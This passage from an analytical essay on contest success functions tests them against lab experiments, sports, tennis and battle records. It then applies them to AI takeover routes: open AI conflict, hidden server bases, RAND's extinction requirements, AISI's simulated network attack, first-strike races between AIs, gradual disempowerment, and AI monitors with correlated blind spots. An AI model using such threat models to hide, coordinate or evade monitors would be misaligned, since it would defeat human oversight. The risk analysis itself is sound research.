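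The gap between leaders and followers seems to have come from the incentives, not from confidence after a victory. In another version, Mago and colleagues lowered $r$ to 0.4 and paid 25 units for each battle won, which makes the stakes in the second battle equal. The leaders then spent 24.4 and the followers 23.3, not a significant difference, and 51% of contests ended after two battles. But effort in this experiment was a number typed into a computer. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) ran a best-of-three experiment with a real task and found that early success did affect later performance, separately from its effect on strategic incentives.

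Discouragement should also make players spend less in sequential contests than in simultaneous ones, because they can stop spending once the result is nearly settled. In the laboratory experiment reported in *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta (2018) found that the winner of the first battle did gain an advantage, but players spent significantly more when the battles came in sequence, because they overspent in every battle. They suggest that players enjoyed winning for its own sake and were reluctant to abandon a contest they had already spent on.

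The prediction fails more clearly when the bigger spender always wins the battle. In *Multi-battle contests*, Mago and Sheremeta (2016) had people play a best-of-three contest of this kind, which should end after two battles. Players bid too little in the first battle and too much afterwards, and many contests went to a third. In the two experiments by Mago and Sheremeta, 62% and 64% of contests ended after two battles, according to Zou and Cai in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*. The first battle's winner won the contest 75% of the time in one experiment, the same rate as if coin tosses had decided the battles, and 80% in the other.

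Zou and Cai's own experiment put 120 people in groups of three or six, with a prize of 1,000 tokens for the first in each group to win two battles. In groups of three with $r = 1$, the predicted average bids in the second battle were 31 tokens for players who had lost the first and 154 for those who had won it. The actual averages were 207 and 300, so the leaders bid about one and a half times as much as the players behind them, rather than the predicted five times.

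These contests were short, so they provide little evidence about whether people would keep fighting when far behind. Zizzo's 2002 experiment used a race to ten victories. Zou and Cai report that the leaders did not bid significantly more than the followers, and that the followers did not always drop out as the gap grew. But Zizzo gave the players fixed budgets, which may have left them little reason to hold back.

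## Checking the calculation against sport, battles and wars

Sport is the easiest place to check the formulas for independent battles. Every game has a clear winner, and the rules fix in advance how many games decide a series. The schedule also makes weak teams play strong ones, whereas a general can often avoid a battle that looks hopeless.

### How often the better team wins

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated the strength of every team in the NBA (basketball), the NFL (American football), the NHL (ice hockey) and MLB (baseball). Win-loss records are a poor guide to strength over a short season, so they used the betting odds on about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016. They first checked the odds against the results and found no sign of bias.

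In their model, the logarithm of a team's odds of winning equals its strength minus its opponent's, with adjustments for home advantage and for chance variation between games. This is the ratio form written in logarithms. But the strengths come from the odds themselves, so the results can't show how winning depends on something an outsider could measure, such as payroll. The results do give the chance of winning a single game, which the binomial formula needs.

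The researchers then drew pairs of teams at random and calculated how likely the better one was to win at a neutral venue. In *Part II*, a blog post about playoffs, Lopez puts the better team's chance of winning a best-of-seven series at about 80% in the NBA but just over 60% in the NHL and MLB. Lopez also calculates how long a series the other leagues would need to match the NBA. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the binomial formula to the better team's median chance of winning one game.

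| League | Better team's median chance in one game | Series length that matches the NBA's best-of-seven | Binomial formula for a series of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 7 | 83% |
| NFL | 64% | 11 | 83% |
| NHL | 57% | 51 | 84% |
| MLB | 56% | 75 | 85% |

The formula gives nearly the same answer in every row, as it should if the four series are equally predictable. The answer is a little above 80% partly because the formula uses one typical pair of teams, whereas Lopez's figure averages over all pairs, including some that are almost even.

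This agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic. Lopez and his colleagues simulated the series from their estimated odds instead of counting the results of real ones, so their calculation shares most of the formula's assumptions. In a real series, one cause can affect several games, as when an injury to a star weakens a team in every remaining game. Stars matter more in the NBA's playoffs than in its regular season, so Lopez thinks the study probably underestimated how predictable those playoffs are.

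Home advantage, like the defender's advantage in war, moves the midpoint without changing the width. Lopez and colleagues found that when the teams are equal, the home side wins 62% of the time in the NBA and 54% in MLB. Most of this advantage cancels out over a series because the teams take turns hosting.

A single game is also made up of smaller contests. Basketball teams score dozens of times in a game and hockey teams only a few, which may partly explain why the better team wins more often in basketball. Basketball teams may also differ more in talent, and the study can't separate the two explanations because both would make the odds more lopsided.

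A long season doesn't guarantee that the best team in a league finishes first. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) calculates that the strongest team has a 31% chance of ending the season with the best record in MLB, where each team plays 162 games, and a 30% chance in the NFL, where each team then played 16. The chance is 32% in the NHL and 45% in the NBA. Baseball's long season roughly makes up for the randomness of its games, but the strongest team still has to finish ahead of 29 others, some of them nearly as good. The formulas for two sides would therefore greatly overstate its chance of finishing first.

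### From a point to a match in tennis

Tennis has several layers of victory rules. A player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win a game, usually six games and a lead of two to win a set, and three sets to win a five-set match. Suppose a player has a 52.5% chance of winning every point, whoever serves. Working upwards through the rules, with a tiebreak at six games all, gives:

- a 56% chance of winning a game
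- a 67% chance of winning a set
- an 80% chance of winning the match.

*Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (2026) reports the same 80% and compares tennis with other racket sports. Its main finding is that the layers hardly affect how steep the odds are. In all six formats it examines, the slope of the match probability at an even match is within 5% of $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$, the slope for a simple majority of $N$ battles, where $N$ is the average number of points.

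The slope for a five-set match is 13.4, the same as for a contest decided by who wins the most of roughly 280 points. A best-of-five match in table tennis has a slope of 7.3, equivalent to about 84 points, and a player needs to win 54.6% of the points to have the same 80% chance of winning the match. So counting the points and ignoring the games and sets gives close to the right answer, at least when the players are nearly equal.

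In tennis the server usually has an advantage, so *Game, Set, Match* (2026) gives each player a separate chance of winning points on their own serve. It also assumes that these chances stay the same throughout a match and from one match to the next, which is harder to defend.

Roger Federer told Dartmouth's graduating students that he won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth, 2024). A player with exactly a 54% chance of winning every point would win about 86% of three-set matches and 91% of five-set matches. Federer therefore won less often than the formula implies, although people often cite his numbers as proof of how far a small edge can go.

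The likely explanation is that 54% is an average over strong and weak opponents and over good and bad days. Raising a player's chance per point from 54% to 57% adds fewer victories than lowering it to 51% takes away. If Federer's chance per point varied between matches with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, his predicted chance of winning a match would fall from 86% to 80%. A player's form on the day affects every point of the match, so it acts as a shared cause. Even in a sport with hundreds of points and fixed rules, a formula that uses only the average edge makes the odds too steep.

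### Exponents from battle records

Tennis data can show how points add up to a match, but not how strength affects the odds of winning a battle. Estimating that effect requires records of battles that include measurements of both sides' forces. Hwang (2009) used two such collections to estimate the decisiveness exponent in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts.

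The older collection covers 315 European battles and gives the number of soldiers on each side. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, but 108 come from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The newer collection has 188 observations from the Second World War and gives the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", a composite score based on more than troop numbers.

Every battle has one winner and one loser, so Hwang tossed a coin to decide which side's result to record. He then used logistic regression to find the exponent that best fitted the wins and losses, adding terms for particular armies and, in the older data, for particular wars.

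| Battles | Measure of strength | Estimated exponent $r$ (standard error) | Chance of winning with twice the enemy's strength | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 older European battles | Number of soldiers | 0.70 (0.12) | 62% | about 515 |
| 188 observations, Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 (0.68) | 91% | 3.6 |

The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.9 for the older exponent and 2.1 to 4.7 for the newer one, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. A side 10% stronger than its enemy would win about 52% of the older battles and 58% of the newer ones.

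Battles may have become much more decisive by the Second World War, and Hirshleifer's account of military technique also supports this. He argued that trenches and machine guns kept decisiveness low on the Western Front in the First World War, where attackers with far larger forces often gained only a few miles. In the Second World War, tanks, aircraft and motorised infantry let commanders concentrate force quickly, so an advantage in strength counted for more.

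The two estimates are an imperfect test of this because they measure strength differently. A count of soldiers leaves out skill, weapons and terrain, so it makes the odds look less steep than a fuller measure would. If the true exponent was 3.42 in both periods and the omitted factors were unrelated to numbers, one standard deviation of those factors would have to be worth a tenfold difference in numbers to bring the estimate down to 0.70. That seems too large, so either decisiveness rose or the combat-power scores exaggerate it. I suspect both are partly true.

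In Hirshleifer's example, an attack that fails with three times the defender's forces could mean that the exponent is low. It could also mean that the midpoint is high, and that an attack with six times the defender's forces would have succeeded easily. Only results at several different ratios can show which explanation is right.

Hwang also tested the ratio form against the logistic form, using a formula that becomes the logistic form when a constant is 0 and the ratio form when it is 1. For the older battles, Hwang estimated the constant at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. This is good evidence for the ratio form in those battles, although Hwang calls the conclusion tentative. A later article, *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012), applied the same approach to battles from both periods and examined what it implies for military budgets and for the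 choice between war and settlement.

### Problems with the battle estimates

Jia and Skaperdas explain why such estimates need caution. Much of the evidence comes from a data set of battles since 1600 that the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy and his research organisation assembled. Military historians rated each side's morale, leadership and other qualities already knowing who had won, so they may have rated the winner's morale higher because it won. Reiter and Stam (1998) defended the ratings, arguing that such a bias would produce very strong correlations between the ratings and victory, whereas they found few significant ones. Their finding makes severe bias less likely but doesn't rule out modest bias. The data set also lacks many entries for artillery, tanks and supplies.

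Measurement error is a problem even when historians are impartial. Nobody can measure morale or intelligence directly, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of soldiers or casualties. Random errors in measured strength usually pull the estimated exponent towards zero.

Another problem is that commanders choose their forces in response to the situation. A general with good troops may attack with fewer of them, which makes numbers look less useful than they are. Results also affect later effort, because a winning side may hold back its reserves and a losing side may retreat. Jia and Skaperdas expect this feedback to matter more in small engagements than in large battles. They recommend removing observations in which the two sides were responding to each other, but it is unclear how many battles would remain.

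Pooling different periods can hide real changes in decisiveness. Rotte and Schmidt (2002) divided the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, while another scholar used only two. The choice of formula is also uncertain, because the ratio, logistic and probit forms (the last assumes that luck follows a bell curve) often fit the same data almost equally well. A statistician who compared the logistic and probit forms using baseball results from 1986 found hardly any difference, though Jia later found that NBA results favoured the probit.

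Rotte and Schmidt's estimates of how various factors changed an attacker's chance of winning a battle give a rough check on Hwang's lower exponent. At the average force ratio of 2.16, raising the ratio by one added about five percentage points to that chance. If the attacker's chance at that ratio was between 30% and 70%, this slope corresponds to a local exponent of about 0.5. Better leadership added about 45 points, better morale 27 and better intelligence 26. Hindsight may have inflated the leadership and morale figures, but the small effect of the force ratio agrees with what Hwang found for the older battles.

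### Strength and victory in whole wars

If the outcome of a war combines the results of many battles, it should depend more closely on strength than the outcome of a single battle does. Eric Min's *Interstate War Battle dataset* (2021) covers 1,708 battles in 97 wars since 1823, an average of nearly 18 per war. In a war of 17 independent battles under the majority rule, a side with twice the other's strength would win about 85% of the time with Hwang's lower exponent and almost always with the higher one.

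The usual measure of national strength does far worse than this. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, which compares countries' military personnel, military spending, population, urban population, energy use, and iron and steel production. It predicted who would prevail in militarised disputes barely better than guessing. Most of these disputes were threats or limited clashes that never became wars, and many ended in stalemate, so the result is only indirect evidence about wars.

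According to Hwang, Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) similarly argues that an army's doctrine and tactics are key to the outcome of modern wars, and that superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant.

Battle counts can also mislead. American forces in Vietnam won most of their large battles, but the United States withdrew and North Vietnam won the war. Min's data are better suited to studying how battles affect the end of a war. He found some evidence that new battlefield results make a negotiated settlement more likely, which means that many wars stop before either side has won the required number of battles. Comparing who won more battles with who won the war would still be useful, but the comparison would have to account for a skirmish and a decisive battle each counting as one.

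### Why strength predicts wars so poorly

Several explanations could reconcile steep odds in theory with weak predictions in practice. One is that the capability ratio is a bad measure of strength. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data, and it predicted disputes about ten times as well, measured by improvement over guessing. So at least some of the failure came from how the old measure combined the data. But the old measure's improvement over guessing was very small, so even ten times as much leaves a lot unexplained. Steel output and population figures also can't show whether an army is well led, however they are combined.

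Unmeasured quality especially damages predictions because it affects many battles at once. Dupuy studied 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. An analyst who counted only men and weapons would have made the same kind of error in all 81, and that error would act as the shock in the common-shock model.

Germany lost the war despite this advantage, so numbers matter as well as quality. A side that fights 20% more effectively has the equivalent of 20% more troops, and an opponent with twice the troops can still overwhelm it.

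Countries also differ in how much of their strength they are willing to use. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam but much less at stake. The formulas depend on the forces a side commits and keeps committing, while the capability ratio measures what it could commit. Players in laboratory contests who fell behind often kept fighting harder than theory predicted, so there is no reliable rule for predicting a country's effort from its stake in a war. Differences in willingness probably matter most when a large country fights far from home and can leave without risking its own survival.

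The wars in the record are also not a random sample of possible wars. Hopeless wars are seldom fought, because the weaker side usually gives way first. As Hwang recounts, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is costly for both sides, so rational leaders who agreed about the likely outcome could settle on terms close to that outcome without fighting. Wars can happen when leaders have private information about their forces or their willingness to fight, or when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

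A simple example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose side A always has twice as many troops as side B. In half of all disputes, B has an advantage, such as better training, that makes the two sides equally strong. Both sides know about it, but later historians can't measure it.

First suppose that war has steep odds, with an exponent of 8. B gives in when it lacks its hidden advantage, because the odds against it are 256 to 1, and fights when it has the advantage, because its chances are then even. Every recorded war is therefore an even match, and historians will find that a side with twice the troops wins only half the time. If every dispute had led to war, A would have won about 75% of the wars.

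Now suppose that war has gradual odds, with an exponent of 1. B has a one-in-three chance of winning even without its hidden advantage, which may be enough to make fighting worthwhile. If B always fights, A wins about 58% of the recorded wars. Strength therefore appears to matter more in this record than in the record of wars with steep odds.

So the weak link between measured strength and victory is poor evidence about how steep the odds of war are. Steep odds can even weaken the link, because they give weaker countries a stronger reason to back down rather than fight. Selection also affects single battles. The average force ratio of 2.16 in Rotte and Schmidt's data suggests that attackers usually waited until they heavily outnumbered the defender. An outnumbered defender who stayed to fight often had some reason to expect success, such as strong fortifications.

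I think poor measurement and selection explain more of the puzzle than the other two causes, since both apply to nearly every war. They are hard to tell apart because, under either one, numbers should matter little in the wars that take place. The way to separate them is to look at wars the weaker side could not avoid, such as those that begin with a surprise attack meant to destroy it. Measured strength should predict the winner much better in those wars than in others if selection is the main cause, but no better if the main cause is poor measurement.

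## Deciding which victory rule an AI takeover would follow

No AI takeover has happened, so analysts can't use past cases to estimate how steep its odds would be. They have to start from accounts of how a takeover might go, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that writers mostly describe AI's threat to human survival vaguely and seldom explain step by step how today's systems could come to pose it.

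Even a rough account usually answers four questions, though, and the answers point to a formula:

- How many parts of the attempt have separate outcomes?
- What do those parts share?
- Can a side retry a part that failed?
- Who needs to win how many parts?

Retries are the one item here that the earlier formulas leave out, and they can change the odds a great deal. The earlier 32-step plan, with a 90% chance of success at each step, succeeds only 3.4% of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 72% of the time. With $r = 1$, the relative strength needed for an even chance falls from 46 to 5.8, and the transition width falls from 23 to 5.9. A retry helps much less if the first attempt failed for a reason that still applies, or if it alerted the other side.

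The table gives provisional answers for four routes to takeover.

| Route | Separate parts | What they share | Retries | Who needs to win what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | Many engagements | Coordination among AIs, common software, supply lines | Usually possible | The side that wins most battles, or gets far enough ahead |
| Plan with indispensable steps | One for each step | The skill of one AI, and secrecy | Possible while failures go unnoticed | The AI needs every step |
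| Single gamble | One | Not applicable | Only if the AI survives failure or another AI tries | The AI needs one success |
| Gradual loss of control | A few sectors, with many decisions in each | Competitive pressure to use AI | Possible until human influence is gone | Disputed |

### Open conflict

Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could win a war against humanity even if none of them were much cleverer than a person. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes they have human-like abilities and coordinate with one another.

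His argument depends on how many AIs there could be. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions.

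Karnofsky writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. If a long series of engagements decided the war, a moderate advantage in this relative strength would make victory nearly certain. But his essay is about which side would be stronger, while the steep odds come from assuming that the engagements are numerous and largely separate.

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so they will keep one another in check. Karnofsky correctly replies that such a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs side with each other, but this makes coordination the most important assumption in the argument. Suppose the AIs together have twice humanity's strength, $r = 1$, and whoever wins a majority of 101 independent battles wins the contest. The AIs win more than 99.9% of the time. If a third of them fight for humanity instead, the remaining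 AIs have four units of strength to the other side's five, and their chance of winning falls to about 13%.

Humans could also respond to an open revolt by attacking or shutting down the sites with most of the servers, so the AIs would first need a safe base. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, hide their activity on a company's own machines, or make a deal with a government. Until they have a base, he expects them mostly to behave, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

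This preparatory stage has a different victory rule from the war itself, because the AIs need only one attempt to set up a secure base to succeed. With twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. However, discovering one base could show investigators how to find the others and persuade governments to shut down far more systems. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that don't stop the world from using AI. If he is wrong, the attempts are not independent and the AIs get fewer of them than the calculation assumes.

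Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligent AI without describing any particular war. As Adler explains in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate hard predictions, such as which steps a superintelligence would take, from easy predictions about the outcome. For example, people can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt but not how individual molecules will move, and that the chess program Stockfish will beat an ordinary player but not which moves it will make.

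The chess comparison supports the view that a much stronger side wins, but it doesn't show which victory rule applies or how much stronger that side has to be. The argument needs only a predictable ending, and that doesn't require small edges to add up over many moves. The ice cube does work that way, because the motions of countless molecules average out, but a player can also lose to Stockfish through one blunder.

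Chess also gives both players the same starting pieces, whereas humanity would begin with more factories, weapons and territory than any AI. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal found that a human can beat Stockfish with enough extra material, but not with a small head start. In one position, titotal had an extra pawn and a rook against a knight, spotted a trap, moved the rook to avoid it and fell into another. So skill can offset a material disadvantage up to a point. Nobody knows where that point would lie in a real conflict, in which the AI could also acquire more material over time.

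Stockfish has blind spots too, but it still beats any human. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that the program evaluates as winning, and concludes that an AI wouldn't need to outperform people at every task to take over. That follows if the contest resembles a majority of battles, where a few defeats matter little, but not if the AI's plan has an indispensable step at which it is weak.

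A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not conclusively settled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. The chess comparison doesn't settle that question either, because it assumes the AI is already far stronger in the abilities that decide the outcome.

### A plan in which every step must work

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

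Nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. A combination of engineered pathogens could be almost completely lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third method, using certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, also looked possible. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, provided the AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

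The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any one:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support once society began to collapse.

If each of these four properties had an independent 50% chance, an AI would have all four only 6% of the time. But they belong to one system, so they are probably related. An AI that can manage a secret industrial project probably also has much of the skill it needs to persuade people and keep its own machines running. If a single underlying ability determined all four, the chance of having them all would be 50%. The objective of causing extinction is the most likely exception, because an AI could become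 more capable without acquiring it. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Extinction is also a much stricter goal than takeover. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI therefore has to win everywhere. If 1,000 communities isolated themselves and each had a 1% chance of escaping, the AI would have about one chance in 23,000 of reaching them all. An AI that only wanted lasting control could leave most of them alone. Vermeer's point that people are adaptable, plentiful and widely dispersed is a good reason to doubt extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover that leaves survivors.

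A long list of requirements can also hide alternatives. RAND's team found two methods of extinction that might work, and an AI would need only one of them. It helps to check whether a proposed chain would really fail without each step, because any workable substitute gives the AI another chance to succeed, as a retry would.

### Testing a chain on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI models through a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which lets researchers measure a chain of this kind. The simplest result is the completion rate, the share of attempts in which a model gets through every step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a model's reliability at each one is the 32nd root of its completion rate.

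| Completion rate | Implied reliability per step | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.6% | 7 steps |
| 10% | 93.1% | 14 steps |
| 30% | 96.3% | 27 steps |
| 60% | 98.4% | 63 steps |
| 90% | 99.7% | 304 steps |

A model that finished three attempts in ten would therefore succeed at about 96% of steps, and it would have to more than halve its failure rate per step to finish six in ten. Such estimates are very uncertain when they come from few attempts. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true completion rate, which corresponds to a success rate of 92% to 98.7% per step.

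Equal difficulty is a rough assumption, since some steps of an attack are routine and others need real ingenuity. Suppose the twentieth step works 30% of the time and the other 31 steps always work. The completion rate is still 30%, but the attack is effectively a single battle because only one step is in doubt. The average number of steps completed per attempt can help distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 18 if all the steps were equally hard and almost 23 if only the twentieth were hard.

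The difference matters for predicting the next model's result. If one step is holding a model back, a single new skill could raise its completion rate from 30% to nearly 100%. If the difficulty is spread evenly, the model has to become more reliable at every step.

The steps are probably not independent either, because the same model attempts all of them. A model that misunderstands the network early on can fail several later steps as a result, while one that understands it well is likely to keep succeeding. When successes cluster like this, more attempts succeed at every step than the average reliability would suggest, so the 32nd root overstates how reliable the model is at a typical step.

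The lack of a live opponent probably matters more than either of these problems. A model can often retry a failed step and lose only time, so the implied reliability already includes some retries. A human defender might notice the failure, disconnect the machine and change the passwords, which could undo steps the attacker had already completed and would make later ones harder. A simulated attack is also designed to have a solution, whereas a real network may have no way through, or several.

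For these reasons, a completion rate is better evidence of whether a model can carry out a long plan than of whether it would beat someone trying to stop it. The real danger isn't necessarily smaller than the rate suggests, because a real attacker can choose among many networks and may need to get into only one. With a 1% chance against each of 300 networks, it would get into at least one 95% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and early failures don't alert the later targets. A break-in would still be only one part of a takeover.

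### A single gamble

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive" for the common view that AI would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". But a sudden event can involve more than a single draw, and the victory rule depends on the number of separate uncertainties rather than how long they take to resolve. An attack that lasts one morning might consist of thousands of separate break-ins, in which case the majority rule or the must-win-all rule could still apply.

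The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a model in which the outcome does depend on one comparison. It concerns a contest between AI systems. The first AI able to disable its rivals prepares an attack, and a rival that is some way behind prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

$$AT < LT + DT$$

where $AT$ is the time it takes to plan and carry out the attack, $LT$ is how far the rival lags behind, and $DT$ is the time the rival needs to prepare its defence. The time each AI takes to become capable enough to attack or defend drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

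Suppose an attack takes 20 days, and the rival is 15 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare a defence. The defence will be ready on day 25, so the attacker wins with five days to spare. If the rival were only five days behind, its defence would be ready on day 15 and the attack would come too late.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe their model as a deterministic contest success function. It involves only one comparison, but the odds are as steep as possible because a small change in the lag can turn certain failure into certain success. A takeover that depends on one event is therefore lottery-like only if luck plays a large part in that event.

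Nobody knows the three times in advance, so a forecaster's odds change more gradually than they would if the times were known. In one example, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The attacker succeeds about 0.3% of the time. If the standard deviations and the other averages stay the same, the attacker's chance rises from 10% to 90% as the average attack time halves from about 24 to about 12. With greater uncertainty about any of the three times, the same rise would require a larger reduction.

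They think the attacker may well have the advantage, partly because small investments in cybersecurity tend to favour offence. In another example, the lag is expected to last months and both attack and defence to take days, and the model gives the first AI at least a 92% chance. None of these examples is based on measurements.

More rivals make victory harder because the attacker must meet another condition for each one and divide its resources among them. This resembles the must-win-all rule, except that the attacker's own speed affects its chances against every rival. If it has a 90% chance against each of five rivals, it beats them all 59% of the time when the outcomes are independent, and 90% of the time when its speed decides all five together.

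In the model, the AI also chooses whether to attack, by comparing the value of holding back with the average value of attacking, weighted by its chance of victory. If it values victory at 100, holding back at 40 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks whenever that chance is above 40%. If it considers a failed attack no worse than holding back, any chance of victory is enough. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals has more reason to defend itself, since one of them might strike first.

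The main limitation here is that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hardly consider humans. They leave out the possibility that people would refuse to build power-seeking AIs, or would detect and disable them, and they assume that any such AIs that survived the contest would shape the future more or less exclusively. An AI that defeats all its rivals has won control over humanity only if that assumption holds.

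A failed takeover attempt might end the chances of the AI that made it, but other AIs could still try. If twenty AIs each make an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Humans would have to stop every attempt, but they could tighten their controls after each failure, which would make 64% too high. Repeated attempts make it harder to treat a takeover as a single event. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to that view more generally.

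### Gradual loss of control

Humanity might also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and states have served people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

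If AI took over this work, that dependence would disappear, and voting and consumer choice would lose much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so can be less responsive to them. This could happen without any AI seeking power. Firms would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would automate their armies and administrations to avoid falling behind other countries.

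Firms and governments each make their own decisions, but they all face much the same incentive. If AI is cheaper and better at a job in one firm, it is probably cheaper and better in the others too. Their thousands of decisions therefore behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, and uncertainty about how strong the incentive will be does not average out.

The victory rule is harder to identify. Suppose people have an independent 80% chance of keeping real influence in each of the three sectors. If influence in one sector is enough to win back the other two, they have a 99% chance of keeping control. That chance falls to 90% if they need two sectors and 51% if they need all three. If one shared cause instead decides all three sectors together, the chance is 80% under any of these rules.

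Kulveit and colleagues dispute the optimistic version, which has some intuitive appeal because people expect states to regulate markets and culture to influence governments. They argue that such influence can just as easily work against human interests. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. These arguments make it likely that humans would lose control of the sectors together, and less likely that they could use one sector to regain the others.

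Kasirzadeh describes another gradual route, which she calls accumulative. Smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment, wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her account allows for local recoveries, so people can sometimes repair the damage and try again.

This route combines many small contests with a single final draw. The small contests determine how fragile society becomes, and therefore how large a shock it can survive. If only a rare shock could cause a collapse, with a 2% chance each year, the risk over twenty years would be 33%. If accumulated damage allowed more ordinary shocks to cause one, raising the chance to 10% each year, the twenty-year risk would be 88%. The collapse would look like bad luck, even though the earlier damage had made it likely. It might not be a takeover, since a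 society can collapse without AI systems gaining control of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, resist and change direction, and what they do depends on how they interpret events. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before the technology arrived. Jedlička also expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds.

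The objection is a little too sweeping, since Kasirzadeh allows for recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. But it identifies a real gap. If countries respond differently, their outcomes are more independent than a shared incentive would suggest, and humans may keep control in some countries and lose it in others. A worldwide movement against AI would also be a shared cause, but it would push outcomes in humanity's favour.

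Much then depends on whether a country that restricts AI can survive competition with those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist competitive pressure will eventually be displaced. If they are right, local successes are temporary, and nearly every major power would have to restrict AI for humans to keep control. If a cautious country could instead protect itself and remain prosperous, a few successes might preserve human control somewhere and give other countries a model to copy.

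Gradual change would also affect the other routes. In the Cold Takes essay, people make AI systems numerous and powerful because it is profitable, and may put them in charge of weapons. A side that gains resources peacefully for years enters any later conflict much stronger relative to its opponent.

### Copies of one model

Several hundred million copies of an AI model have the same learned parameters, so they don't provide several hundred million independent chances of takeover. A message that deceives one copy will probably deceive many others, and a situation that leads one to turn against its users may lead the rest to do the same.

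Whether similarity between AI copies makes a takeover more likely depends on how many copies the takeover needs. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of trying to escape human control. If they decide independently, at least one is almost certain to try. If they all decide alike, there is a 99% chance that none will try and a 1% chance that all will. Now suppose that a plan works only if at least half the copies join, and each has a 40% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that enough will join is less than one in a billion. If they all decide alike, it is 40%.

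In practice the correlation will be imperfect, because copies receive different instructions, work on different tasks and see different information. A real group of copies would probably fall between these two extremes.

Similarity among the AIs can also help the human side, because one countermeasure might work against every copy. That risk would limit the AIs' overall chance of victory however many battles they fought, as the broken code does in the earlier example.

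Human defences may have the same weakness if they rely on AI. Suppose a developer uses an AI monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor with unrelated blind spots would cut the misses to 1%, but adding another copy of the first would leave them close to 10%. Using a copy of the model being monitored would be even worse, because whatever leads the model to cause harm might also lead the copy to overlook it. Monitors built from different models should fail more independently, though models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same harmful actions.

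## How long an AI would spend between hopeless and near-certain odds

The transition width measures strength, not time. How long an AI would take to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of takeover also depends on how fast its strength grows relative to humanity's. If relative strength doubles every $d$ months and the width is $W$, the time in months is

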